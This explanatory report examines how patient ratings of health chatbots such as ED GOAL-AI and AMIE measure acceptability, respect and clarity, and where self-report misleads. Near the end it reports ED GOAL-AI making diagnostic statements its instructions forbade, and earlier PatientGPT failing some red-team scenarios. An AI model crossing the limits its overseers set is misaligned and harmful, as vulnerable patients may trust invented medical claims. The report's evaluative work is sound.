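# Patient ratings of conversational AI in healthcare: acceptability, respect and clarity as outcomes, and the limits of self-report

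## What patient-facing health AI does and what can be measured

Patient-facing conversational AI is software that talks with patients, in text or speech, about their health or care. The idea dates to 1966, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Simpler programs match keywords and return prewritten replies. In *Conversational Agents in Health Care*, Tudor Car, Dhinagaran and colleagues (2020) found 47 reports on such programs in health care, only 11 of them randomized trials. They called for proper evaluation of the programs' acceptability, safety and effectiveness.

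Most current systems run on a large language model, which composes a new reply each time. This makes them more flexible than keyword programs but much harder to check, since a tester could read every reply of a keyword program before release. Palmer (2026), in *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*, quotes a development director at the medical records company Epic who explains that no test script can cover everything a patient might say to a system that uses a language model. Evaluators therefore have to judge actual conversations, and the patient who has just had one is the easiest judge to reach and usually the cheapest.

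### The main jobs

In history taking, the software asks what a doctor would ask before examining someone, such as what the trouble is, when it started and what other illnesses the patient has had. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AMIE, a Google system, and 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to fill gaps in what the patient has told it. It then summarizes the patient's account for the patient to correct, and suggests possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor receives the transcript and a summary before the visit.

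Some hospital products are more rigid. PatientGPT, which the company K Health built for Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut, switches to an intake mode when patients ask about their own symptoms. In this mode it asks questions based on fixed clinical flowcharts, and Palmer describes its tone as more brusque. If the answers point to urgent or emergency care, the chatbot directs the patient there and won't take further questions. This design may well make the chatbot safer but less courteous.

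Visit preparation serves the patient more than the doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in a Google phone app. The agent asks what the appointment is for, describes what will probably happen there, answers general health questions and builds a list of things to ask. It develops the idea of the question prompt list, a sheet of suggested questions that clinics hand to patients.

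A third job is explanation. PatientGPT puts laboratory results into plain language and flags possible drug interactions, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Patients also need explanations at discharge, when they go home with instructions about medicines, follow-up and the symptoms that mean they should return.

Values conversations are the most delicate of these uses. The software asks seriously ill people what matters to them, so that doctors know before they must choose, for example, between a ventilator and comfort care. Only 37% of seriously ill older adults report having had such a conversation with a physician, and on average it takes place 33 days before death, according to figures cited in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues,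 2026). The team built ED GOAL-AI, a voice agent for the emergency department (ED). It asks five questions, beginning with "What does a good day look like for you?", in about five minutes, while clinicians often need more than 20 for the standard guide. Its instructions forbid any statement about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment.

One tool can do several of these jobs. *Investigating Implicit Adaptivity for an LLM-based Companion for low-acuity Patients* (Klein, 2026) describes a companion being designed for emergency departments that would reassure people while they wait, explain how the department works, help them find their way around and gather their medical details for the staff.

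### How many people use it

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 34% of American adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand laboratory results. The health policy research organization KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults consult AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

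Most of this traffic goes to general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI told reporters that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care. By comparison, Hartford HealthCare offered PatientGPT to tens of thousands of patients in April 2026, after trying it in about 400 conversations. Use also falls steeply with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over in the Pew survey. A hospital that offers such a tool to older patients is therefore often giving them something they would not have sought out. The patients who tried ED GOAL-AI, for example, had a mean age of 74.

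People can find a chatbot's answer helpful without being able to check it. In a Pew survey, 95% of users said the information they got was at least somewhat helpful. But in a KFF survey, 44% of all adults said they had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot.

### Five questions about one conversation

Ruth Marsh, an invented patient, is 74 and has tripped on a kerb and hit her head. She sits in a crowded emergency department with a headache while a tablet asks her questions aloud. The voice uses her surname, waits when she forgets what she was saying and asks what worries her most. She is worried about her husband, who cannot manage alone at night. In short sentences, the voice tells her that the symptoms of a minor head injury usually fade within about two weeks, and that she needs help at once if she vomits repeatedly, becomes increasingly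 drowsy or her headache gets worse.

All of this is correct, but the software never asks about her medicines. Mrs Marsh takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding inside the skull more likely after a fall, and doctors often order a scan for that reason. She also had to answer a question about alcohol within earshot of two strangers, and she says afterwards that she would rather not do this again. She calls the advice perfectly clear, but when a nurse asks her to repeat it, she remembers the warning about vomiting, forgets the one about drowsiness and says she plans to go home and sleep it off.

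| Question | Mrs Marsh's conversation | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Was the content correct? (accuracy) | Yes | A reference standard, such as a guideline or the confirmed diagnosis |
| Was anything dangerous said or missed? (safety) | Yes, nobody learned of the blood thinner | A clinician who reviews the whole conversation |
| Did she accept it? (acceptability) | Not really; she would not repeat it | The patient |
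| Did she feel respected? (respectfulness) | Yes | The patient |
| Was it clear? | She felt so, but took away half the advice | The patient for felt clarity, a test for understanding |

Mrs Marsh cannot answer the safety question, however honest she is, because she does not know that a question was left out of the conversation. A clinician reading the transcript would quickly notice the omission but would not know about the two strangers.

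A reference standard is the best available account of the truth, set independently of the system being tested. For AMIE, three internists read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, without seeing AMIE's output, and agreed on a final diagnosis. This standard was still imperfect, because no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and some complaints went away, which left the clinic doctor's first impression as the reference diagnosis. The score also depends on what counts as a correct answer. The right diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among the first seven in 90%.

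Assessing safety requires someone to check for what the AI leaves out. In the AMIE study, a physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and was told to interrupt if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, marked distress over the AI or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested health agents with simulated patients. Even the best models failed on 1–3% of cases, partly because they left out crisis resources in an emergency.

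Such percentages mean little without knowing which cases were tested. When Hartford's testers tried to break PatientGPT, it failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios. Adam Rodman, a Boston internist who studies clinical reasoning, told Palmer that this rate is not abnormal for such an attack, and that it is hard to interpret because the testers did not specify the scenarios. K Health's founder said the subsequent pilot of 400 real conversations showed no apparent safety problems. If each conversation carries an independent chance *p* of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in 400 is (1 − *p*)^400, which drops to 5% only when *p* reaches about 0.75%. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, the pilot's result is therefore compatible with up to about 75 serious failures in every 10,000 conversations.

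Many published evaluations involve no patients. In *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability*, three senior urologists scored five chatbots' answers to 58 questions about a painful bladder condition. They gave ChatGPT the highest score for accuracy and DeepSeek the highest for empathic communication, so a chatbot that leads on one quality may not lead on the other. A urologist's empathy score is a judgement about wording and cannot show that a patient felt respected. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, a similar exercise, explicitly warns that its findings are not evidence of patient outcomes.

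Only a few projects have had more than one judge rate the same conversations. Tan and colleagues had patients and clinicians do so, and found no significant correlation between the two groups' ratings.

### Reading the scores

Most patient ratings use a five-point scale. In the agreement version, the patient reads a statement such as "The questions were easy to understand" and picks an answer from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Other versions change the labels, so the top answer might be "completely respectful".

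Researchers then have to summarise the answers. The top-box score is the share of people who choose the most favourable answer. The top-two-box score also counts the second most favourable, and Tan and colleagues used it, counting a 4 or a 5 as positive. The choice of score can hide or reveal a difference. Suppose 100 patients rate each of two chatbots. The first gets 60 fives, 30 fours and 10 threes, and the second gets 40 fives, 50 fours and 10 threes. Both have a top-two-box score of 90%, but their top-box scores are 60% and 40%.

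Scores also bunch at the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. Of the 55 patients who tried ED GOAL-AI, 52 called it "completely respectful". An improved version could raise that count by three at most, so the improvement would hardly show in answers to this question. Only 36 gave the top answer for ease of conversation, which left more room to tell a better version from a worse one.

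Reliability means that a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. A reliable question would draw the same answer from Mrs Marsh an hour later if nothing had happened in between. With expert raters the concern is whether two of them agree, and raw agreement flatters them. If two reviewers each call 90% of answers safe and do so at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The statistic kappa corrects for this:

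κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two such reviewers who agreed on 90% of answers would score only 0.44. The three urologists' agreement score for safety was 0.822, which is high.

A measure is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. When Mrs Marsh calls the advice "perfectly clear", she may be giving a reliable and valid report of how it felt to her. But her answer is not a valid measure of what she understood, and asking her again would not make it valid.

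Three other terms are often confused. Patient experience is what happened during a patient's care, such as whether the software gave her a chance to say what worried her. A questionnaire about this is called a patient-reported experience measure. Satisfaction is her overall judgment of the care, which depends partly on what she expected, so two people with the same experience can differ. A health outcome is what happens to her health, for instance whether doctors find a bleed in time, and she can come to harm even if she had a good experience and said she was satisfied.

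### What is different about acute care

Much of the evidence comes from calmer settings than an emergency department. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study used their own phones before a planned appointment. Patients in the AMIE study typed at a computer up to five days before their visit, after clinic staff had determined that they did not need emergency care.

An ED patient may be in pain, frightened and short of breath, and may be meeting the doctor for the first time. Klein points out that stress and pain make people less able or willing to explain how they want an AI system to behave, and answering a survey afterwards is similarly demanding. Urgency also makes errors more serious because there is less time to catch them. If a visit-preparation tool fails to ask about blood thinners, the doctor has days to notice, but in Mrs Marsh's case the doctor may have only hours.

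Patients in a waiting area depend on staff to decide who is seen next and what treatment they get, so they may hesitate to criticize a tool the department has given them. The software also rarely comes without human support. In the ED GOAL-AI study, a member of the research team stayed at the bedside throughout to help with technical problems, and a physician trained in these conversations was on call for patients who became distressed. A high rating for respect in that setting may be partly due to the people in the room.

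Patients and staff disagree about where such a tool belongs. In Klein's workshops and interviews, clinical staff often pictured AI as an early point of contact that would make the department more efficient, while patients strongly valued meeting a person first. Klein's design therefore limits the companion to the time patients spend waiting.

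## How acceptability, respect and clarity are turned into survey questions

Researchers took up acceptability because patients refuse or abandon treatments that might help them. Respect and clear explanation come from surveys about how hospitals and health systems treat people. Most questionnaires on these topics predate large language models and were designed for rating doctors, hospitals or treatments. Researchers who want to know what patients think of a chatbot tend to reword one of these questionnaires or write a few questions of their own.

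### Acceptability

For years researchers measured acceptability without defining it. Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2017), in *Acceptability of healthcare interventions*, examined 43 systematic reviews with some form of the word in their titles and found that none explicitly defined it. Twenty-three of the reviews relied entirely on behaviour, such as how many people dropped out of treatment. Twelve used what people said about the treatment, and eight used both. None of the reviews stated how many people would have to drop out before a treatment counted as unacceptable.

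Dropping out is a poor measure of acceptability because people leave for many reasons, including that they feel better. Brodeur and colleagues report that 14 of the 114 patients who started a session with AMIE did not complete it. The recorded reasons were system failures, patients' technical problems, departures from the study protocol and two patients who were ineligible. The 88% completion rate therefore reflects technical and procedural problems more than whether patients minded talking to an AI.

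Sekhon and colleagues proposed defining acceptability as how appropriate an intervention seems to the people who give or receive it, based on their thoughts and feelings about it beforehand or afterwards. Their Theoretical Framework of Acceptability divides acceptability into seven components. The right-hand column below applies them to Mrs Marsh, the invented patient with the head injury.

| Component | Meaning | Mrs Marsh and the tablet |
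|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | How the person feels about taking part | Whether she liked or disliked the conversation |
| Burden | How much effort it seems to take | Answering questions with a headache |
| Ethicality | How well it fits the person's values | Discussing alcohol within earshot of strangers |
| Intervention coherence | Whether the person understands what it is and how it works | Whether she knows who will read her answers |
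| Opportunity costs | What the person gives up to take part | Time she could have spent phoning her husband |
| Perceived effectiveness | Whether it seems likely to achieve its purpose | Whether she thinks the doctor will now know what matters |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence in being able to do what is required | Whether she feels able to use the tablet |

Perceived effectiveness is easy to misread as actual effectiveness. Mrs Marsh may well believe that the doctor now has all the important facts, and that belief would raise her acceptability score even though nobody has heard about the blood thinner.

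In ordinary use, "acceptable" also implies that people are willing to take part. Sekhon and colleagues deliberately left willingness out of the seven components. They expect acceptability to predict whether people intend to take part, and the prediction would be circular if the scale also measured that intention. Many studies of health AI are less strict and often use a question such as "Would you use this again?" to measure acceptability as a whole.

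The framework also separates acceptability from satisfaction. People can judge whether they expect something to be acceptable before they try it, but they can be satisfied or dissatisfied only after they have experienced it. Patients who decline to use a hospital chatbot never reach the questionnaire at the end, so asking everyone about acceptability at the start would at least record their objections.

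### The acceptability questionnaire

Five years later the same team turned the framework into a questionnaire, described in *Development of a theory-informed questionnaire to assess the acceptability of healthcare interventions* (Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis, 2022). They collected 138 existing questions from 35 papers, discarded 107 and wrote 34 new ones. Eight judges from a university psychology group then rated, from −10 to +10, how confident they were that each of the 65 questions matched each component. Thirty-nine questions had a median rating of at least 5 for at least one component, but six of these matched more than one. None matched opportunity costs, so the team wrote a new question for that component.

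The generic version has one question for each component, with two alternative questions for ethicality. It also asks about acceptability overall, because nobody knows how much weight each component should carry. Researchers replace the bracketed text with wording for their own intervention, so "How much effort did it take to [engage with intervention]?" might become "How much effort did it take to answer the tablet's questions?"

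To see whether people understood the questions, the team asked 20 volunteers to think aloud while answering a version about the COVID-19 vaccine. All 20 managed the questions on feelings, effort, effectiveness and what they had to give up, but some had trouble with coherence, self-efficacy and ethicality. Of the ten who had already been vaccinated, five questioned the content of an item about moral consequences. The volunteers came from Twitter and answered on a video call with a researcher to help them, which is much easier than answering from a trolley in an emergency department. The team left further testing of the questionnaire's measurement properties to later work and advised researchers to pilot their own version before using it.

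Whether patients really distinguish seven components is still unclear. Muteebwa, Muwanguzi and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric evaluations of the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability (TFA)*, gave a seven-question version about HIV self-testing to 377 young women in Uganda. The answers rose and fell together, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.889. Alpha describes how consistently a set of questions ranks people, and in its simplest form it depends on only two quantities:

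α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. With seven questions, an alpha of 0.889 implies an average correlation of about 0.53.

Muteebwa and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the questionnaire measures a single thing, overall acceptability. A standard index of how well the single-factor model fit the answers was 0.173, and researchers usually look for 0.95 or more. The women's answers could reflect one general impression, several overlapping judgements or a habit of giving similar answers from one question to the next. Until someone settles this, it is better for a chatbot study to report the seven answers separately than to average them. An average would also hide which problem needs fixing, since a burdensome tool and an intrusive one could get the same score.

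### A shorter alternative

Many researchers prefer quicker measures. *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* (Weiner, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) presents scales for acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility, each with four statements answered from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". *Blurring the lines* (Fehlberg, Stark and colleagues, 2024) lists the key words in each scale. For acceptability, people say whether they approve of the intervention, like it, welcome it and find it appealing. For appropriateness, they say whether it is fitting, suitable, applicable and a good match, and for feasibility, whether it is easy, doable, possible and implementable.

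The scales take a minute or two and are free to use, but they are much narrower than Sekhon's framework. All four acceptability statements express approval in slightly different words. This similarity helps produce a high alpha (0.85 in the main test), but the ratings don't show why a patient disapproves. Mrs Marsh would probably give low ratings, and the hospital would not learn that the problem was the lack of privacy.

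Weiner and colleagues tested the questions on 326 American mental health counsellors and no patients. Each counsellor read a short story about a therapist considering a new way to track clients' progress, then rated the new method from the therapist's point of view rather than their own. When some of them repeated the exercise with the same story, a median of seven weeks later, their ratings were reasonably stable, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.88 after correction for measurement error.

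The test gave less convincing evidence that acceptability and appropriateness are different things. The team mistakenly left out two of the eight planned stories, both of which contrasted acceptability with appropriateness. Across the remaining six, the two scores correlated at 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.36 in the two stories that still contrasted the qualities, so raters can tell acceptability from appropriateness when the difference is obvious. Fehlberg and colleagues gave the scales to Australian genetics clinicians who were dealing with a real programme and again found a strong correlation between acceptability and appropriateness. They suggest testing whether one scale could replace another.

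The scales have no agreed pass mark. An average of 4.2 out of 5 for a chatbot is better than 3.8, other things being equal, but research on the scales doesn't show that patients will use a tool that scores 4.2.

Some of the wording does not suit patients. Clinicians and managers can judge whether a tool is "implementable" because they know the staffing and the computer systems, whereas patients can say whether it was easy to use. "A good match" is also ambiguous unless the question says for what, since a chatbot might suit a sprained ankle but not chest pain.

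### Respect and clear explanation

In 2000, the World Health Organization (WHO) made respect a formal part of how health systems are assessed. It introduced the concept of responsiveness, meaning how well a system meets people's legitimate expectations about matters other than their health. According to the literature review *Health system responsiveness*, this remains the most influential of eight ways of framing the concept, though it is not universally accepted.

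WHO's version has eight domains. Four concern respect for the person: dignity, autonomy, confidentiality and communication. The others are prompt attention, choice of provider, decent surroundings and access to family and other support. Communication was not always a separate domain. De Silva reports in *A Framework for measuring responsiveness* that a meeting of 35 experienced researchers thought information and communication important enough to have their own domain.

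Dignity, as described in *Theoretical foundations and mechanisms of health systems responsiveness*, includes an appropriate tone, being taken seriously, privacy, and treatment as an equal human being, without stigma. Autonomy covers informed consent and the right to refuse treatment. These distinctions are useful for software because a developer can make a chatbot polite with a line of instructions, but respectfulness in the fuller sense also requires that patients feel their views count, for example because they can correct a summary or decline a question.

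The survey questions are short. *Health system responsiveness to older adults with functional limitations and socio-economic vulnerability* describes an Indian survey in which older adults rated their "experience of being treated respectfully" on a scale from very good to very bad. They separately rated how clearly providers had explained things and whether staff had made sure they could talk in private. Mrs Marsh could describe her experience quite well on these questions by giving the tablet top marks for respect and explanation and a low mark for privacy. But the survey did not ask about autonomy, so a hospital that borrowed its questions would not find out whether patients felt free to say no to the AI.

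HCAHPS, the US national survey of hospital patients, measures frequency instead. After an overnight stay, adults report how often nurses treated them with courtesy and respect, listened carefully and explained things in a way they could understand. They answer the same questions about doctors. The choices are "never", "sometimes", "usually" and "always". Hospitals' published results emphasize the top-box score, which is the share of patients who answer "always".

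The survey's developers tested it with adults who had left hospital after an inpatient stay. It doesn't cover people who go home straight from the emergency department, who have a separate survey. Its answer options also depend on repeated contact. A patient who has met dozens of nurses over four days can say that they "usually" explained things clearly, but someone who has spoken to an AI once, for five minutes, cannot. Researchers can replace the options with a scale from "not at all" to "completely", but they then can't compare their results with those of thousands of hospitals, which is the main attraction of HCAHPS.

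The Feeling Heard and Understood measure, used in palliative care, comes closer to the purpose of a values conversation. Patients rate four statements from "not at all true" to "completely true". The statements cover whether they felt heard and understood, whether the provider and team put their best interests first, whether the team saw them as a person and not just someone with a medical problem, and whether it understood what was important in their life. The developers wrote and tested the measure for palliative care outpatients, who typically know their team.

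Replacing "this provider and team" with "the AI" changes the meaning of all four statements. A patient can reasonably say that she felt heard, because she is reporting her own feeling. But to say that the AI saw her as a person, she has to decide whether software can see anyone that way. Some patients will answer no on principle after an excellent conversation, and others will answer yes because the wording was warm. A tool such as ED GOAL-AI adds another ambiguity because it passes the patient's answers to doctors. She may feel that the software understood her but doubt that the doctor will read what she said.

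### Questions first written about doctors

The AMIE study drew most heavily on the assessment of doctors. Brodeur and colleagues gave patients the full patient questionnaire from the General Medical Council, the UK regulator of doctors. In the original version, patients rate how good a doctor was at being polite, putting them at ease, listening, assessing their condition, explaining it, involving them in decisions and arranging treatment. They also say whether they trust the doctor to keep information confidential, believe the doctor is honest and trustworthy, have confidence in the care and would be happy to come back.

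British doctors collect these ratings as part of the regular checks on their fitness to practise. The questionnaire's developers tested it with those doctors' own patients, and a doctor needs answers from several dozen patients before the average is reliable. That average describes one doctor over many consultations, whereas an AI system can change during a study. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become slow, and the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the average rating still combines two versions of the software.

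On four questions, more than 20% of patients indicated that they could not rate the item or that it did not apply. These questions concerned involvement in treatment decisions, the treatment plan, confidence in the care and willingness to return. This is to be expected, because AMIE did not treat anyone. Questions about confidentiality and honesty received unusually many neutral answers. Few patients can know where a chatbot stores a transcript, whereas they know something about the professional rules that require doctors to keep secrets.

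Researchers have to decide whether to count "cannot rate" answers when they calculate the share of favourable ratings. Suppose 100 patients answer a question, 25 choose "cannot rate" and 60 of the other 75 give a favourable answer. The favourable share is 80% if the researchers exclude the "cannot rate" answers and 60% if they include them. Both figures are correct, but the 80% describes only patients who felt able to judge. Brodeur and colleagues described most ratings as favourable after excluding these answers, and they reported the exclusion.

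The AMIE team also used parts of PACES, a practical examination that physicians in the United Kingdom take during their training. In the examination, experienced doctors watch a candidate with a patient and mark several skills. The AMIE team had both patients and a panel of doctors fill in the sections on managing patients' concerns and maintaining patients' welfare. The same mark may not mean the same thing from an examiner and a patient, because the examiner has seen many candidates and been taught what a satisfactory performance looks like, while the patient has only her own past appointments to compare with. On the criteria that both groups rated, the doctors tended to give higher marks.

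A third set of items covered building a relationship with the patient. It came from a rubric of best practices in patient-centred communication, which began as recommendations to doctors rather than as a tested patient questionnaire. Such a rubric is a sensible list of things to look for in a conversation, but it comes with no evidence that patients understand the items as the researchers do.

All these ratings may partly reflect the supervising physician's work, because patients filled in the survey only after the physician had talked with them, answered their concerns and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. If AMIE left something unclear and the physician then cleared it up, a patient thinking of the whole session could honestly rate the explanation as clear.

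### Usability and attitudes to AI

Engineers have their own tradition of asking users what they think. The System Usability Scale, which the British engineer John Brooke devised in 1986 for office computer systems, has ten statements, each with the usual five-point agreement scale. The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". Researchers score it like this:

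score = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) for odd items + sum of (5 − answer) for even items]

Suppose Mrs Marsh answers 2, 4, 5, 4 and 4 to the favourable statements, which gives her 1 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 points. She answers 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 to the unfavourable ones, which gives her another 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 18. Multiplying her total of 32 by 2.5 gives a score of 80 out of 100. This score is not a percentage. It is well above the average for ordinary products, which is about 68.

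Alternating favourable and unfavourable statements protects against one kind of careless answering, because anyone who gives the same answer to all ten scores exactly 50. The four acceptability statements from Weiner and colleagues are all favourable, so a person who agrees with everything scores 4 out of 5.

People have used the scale for decades to rate software, websites and devices, so its behaviour is well known. It fits a hospital conversation less well. Mrs Marsh gave her lowest answer to the first statement, that she would like to use the system frequently, but few people want to visit an emergency department often. None of the ten statements concerns respect or the clarity of the medical content, so a chatbot that is easy to use could score well even if its advice is brusque or confusing.

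The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, from Ulster University, is meant to fill some of these gaps. *Development and Usability Assessment of a Health Education Conversational Agent* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 16 statements, again alternating between favourable and unfavourable, with a total score out of 100. They cover things a general scale omits, such as whether the chatbot seemed friendly, understood what the user typed and gave relevant answers. This makes it the better choice for a chatbot, although rating friendliness does not fully measure respect, and its developers designed it for chatbot users in general rather than acutely ill patients. It has also been tested much less than the System Usability Scale.

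The General Attitudes towards AI Scale is a different kind of questionnaire, which measures what people think of AI as a whole. Some of its statements describe AI's benefits and others its dangers. It was tested with British adults who answered online. Its statements are already about AI, so they need no rewording, but they aren't about any particular system. Brodeur and colleagues gave it to patients before and after their conversation with AMIE, and again after the doctor's appointment. Attitudes became more favourable after the conversation and stayed that way, which suggests that talking to AMIE did not put patients off AI. The change does not show that AMIE was clear or respectful, because a patient can be impressed by the technology but confused about her diagnosis.

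### Questions written for one study

Researchers often add their own questions because no existing scale covers what they want to know. Kang and colleagues tested a chatbot that answers questions from patients with stomach cancer at a hospital in Shanghai. In the test, 28 patients completed a usability questionnaire and also rated whether the chatbot's answers matched what they had asked. The mean usability score was 91.9 out of 100. The mean for the extra question was 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 69 out of 100.

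The home-made question may have revealed a weakness that the overall score did not show, which would be useful to a developer. But only two patients and a nurse had checked whether the question made sense. Nobody knows how other chatbots would score on it, or whether the same patients would answer the same way a day later. The wording could account for part of the gap between 92 and 69.

Even simple survey questions can go wrong in unforeseen ways. "Would you recommend this?" and "Would you use it again?" seem to be direct tests of acceptability, and both appear in the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, a widely used eight-question scale from mental health care. In *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, McGrath, El-Vecih and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to 337 Syrians who had used mental health services in a conflict zone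 and asked them to explain their answers.

Forty-one people said they would not recommend the service. Thirty-four of them, nearly all women, gave the stigma of mental illness as their reason, not the quality of the service. Recommending it would reveal that they had been there. Men were much more likely than equally satisfied women to say they would recommend it, so comparing the sexes on this question would have been misleading. The question about returning, by contrast, overstated satisfaction. Of the 46 least satisfied people, 45 said they would come back, and many explained that they had nowhere else to go.

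Both problems also have counterparts outside war zones, in American and British hospitals. Patients may hesitate to recommend a chatbot that asked about drinking or dying, however well it did so. A patient who says they would use the tablet again may mean that it was good, or that it was better than waiting another hour with nothing to do. McGrath and colleagues could distinguish such explanations only because they had added an open question to each item, which is an easy precaution.

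### What studies measure and report

Earlier reviews of health chatbots look favourable partly because of how they count results. Milne-Ives, de Cock and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agents in Health Care*, found "positive or mixed" results for satisfaction in 26 of 31 studies. That category combines chatbots that everyone liked with chatbots that divided their users. Studies that had not examined an outcome were counted as "neutral or negative", so the count could overstate or understate satisfaction. The reviewers also read users' own comments and found opinions more mixed than the count suggested.

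The most recent evidence on how researchers use the acceptability framework covers health care generally. *Application of the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability in healthcare interventions* (Ghiglieri, McCullough and colleagues, 2026) identified 165 studies that had used the framework or planned to, of which 91 were only trial registrations. Researchers measured acceptability, or planned to, only after the intervention in 116 of the 165 studies and only before it in six. Most studies therefore miss people who were put off at the start, although the framework was explicitly meant to be used early as well.

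Sixty-six of the 165 did not specify which components they would measure. Most of these were registrations, which tend to be brief, so the published studies may give more detail. Of the 22 that chose only some of the components, 15 left out ethicality, perhaps because the question is hard to word, as the think-aloud test found. This is a serious omission for conversational AI, because ethicality is the component that best covers privacy and whether it is proper to let a machine ask about death. Ghiglieri and colleagues propose a checklist so that readers can see what a study measured and when.

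Reporting guidelines for AI studies offer little help in turning these outcomes into survey questions. DECIDE-AI, published by an international group in 2022, covers the first clinical tests of AI systems that support decisions. It recommends that researchers report who used the system, how they evaluated its usability and how patients contributed to the study's design and conduct. It is designed mainly for systems used by clinicians. CHART, published in 2025, covers studies of the health advice that chatbots give. It concentrates on the exact model, the prompts and how researchers judged the answers, which readers need to know to repeat the test. Neither guideline prescribes a questionnaire for patients, and a study could follow either one without asking patients whether the chatbot was respectful.

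## Pilot studies with patients in emergency and urgent care

In two recent pilot studies, patients seeking emergency or urgent care rated a conversation with an AI. ED GOAL-AI talked with older patients in an emergency department about what mattered to them, and AMIE took medical histories from patients who had booked urgent appointments at a clinic. Both studies were single-arm, meaning they had no comparison group.

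### ED GOAL-AI

Rahman and colleagues enrolled 55 patients in the emergency department of a large North American teaching hospital. People aged 50 or over could take part if they had heart failure, chronic lung disease, chronic kidney disease or metastatic cancer, or if they had a milder form of one of these and a hospital stay in the past year. Anyone aged 70 or over could also take part, and 35 of the 55 qualified by age alone. The title of a Northeastern Global News article about the study's journal publication in July 2026, *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care*, is therefore misleading about the patients. All 55 spoke English and were well enough to consent, and about nine in ten were White.

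The researcher at the bedside did not prompt the patient. The agent spoke through a tablet's speaker and had no face. After asking about a good day, it asked how patients understood their medical problems and what mattered most to them in future care. It then asked whether they had told the people closest to them what care they would accept, and what would be most important if time became short. It acknowledged each answer and could ask up to two follow-up questions if an answer was vague or brief. Conversations averaged four and a half minutes.

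The team ran the agent on local hardware so that what patients said about dying would not go to an outside company. This limited them to a small language model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on 500 synthetic conversations based on transcripts of real ones, partly so that it would respond sympathetically when patients were upset. They also slowed its speech by 10% and made it wait longer when a patient paused.

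Afterwards, patients answered four questions about acceptability, respectfulness, clarity and ease, each on a five-point scale. The table shows the counts Rahman and colleagues report and the completion rate. The last column shows a 95% confidence interval, calculated for this report using Wilson's method. The interval is the range of true rates that fit the observed rate in a sample of this size.

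| Result | Patients | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it "completely respectful" | 52 of 55 | 95% | 85–98% |
| Completed the conversation | 49 of 55 | 89% | 78–95% |
| Found it acceptable | 46 of 55 | 84% | 72–91% |
| Gave the top answer for ease | 36 of 55 | 65% | 52–77% |

The intervals account only for chance. They are calculated as if the 55 were a random sample of similar patients, but these were patients whose clinicians had allowed them to be approached and who then agreed to take part.

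The paper gives a second figure for acceptability, "over 90%", which is at least 50 of the 55 patients. This figure and the 46 can both be correct if the 46 includes only patients who answered "completely acceptable" and the higher figure adds those who answered "somewhat acceptable". In that case, at least four of the other nine patients still gave a favourable answer. Northeastern Global News reports that 46 patients found the system acceptable, so a reader could easily conclude that the other nine objected to it. A hospital could honestly quote either percentage, but it should also state which answers it counted.

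Ease had the lowest share of top answers. Rahman and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how hard it is to talk about the end of life rather than a problem with the interface. That is plausible, but a patient who found the subject painful and one who couldn't hear the tablet could both have given a low rating for ease, and the survey had no separate question about the device to distinguish them.

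### When the conversation went wrong

Six conversations ended early. One patient asked to stop, and clinical care interrupted another conversation. The other four ended for technical reasons: the agent made diagnostic statements in one and kept repeating a question in two, and the audio failed in one.

The invented diagnosis was the most serious of these because it went against the agent's instructions. The researchers ended the conversation. Smit Desai, whose laboratory developed the agent, told Northeastern Global News that the response was "not very nice". An older person in an emergency department may well believe a medical statement from a device the hospital gave them. Rahman and colleagues argue that such an event breaches a boundary and shouldn't count as an ordinary performance error.

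The ratings barely reflect these failures. The paper doesn't state whether the six patients who didn't finish their conversations filled in the survey, but at least three of them must have, because 52 patients called the agent "completely respectful" and only 49 finished. Only two of the six stopped for reasons other than a technical failure, so at least one patient whose conversation broke down for technical reasons gave this top rating.

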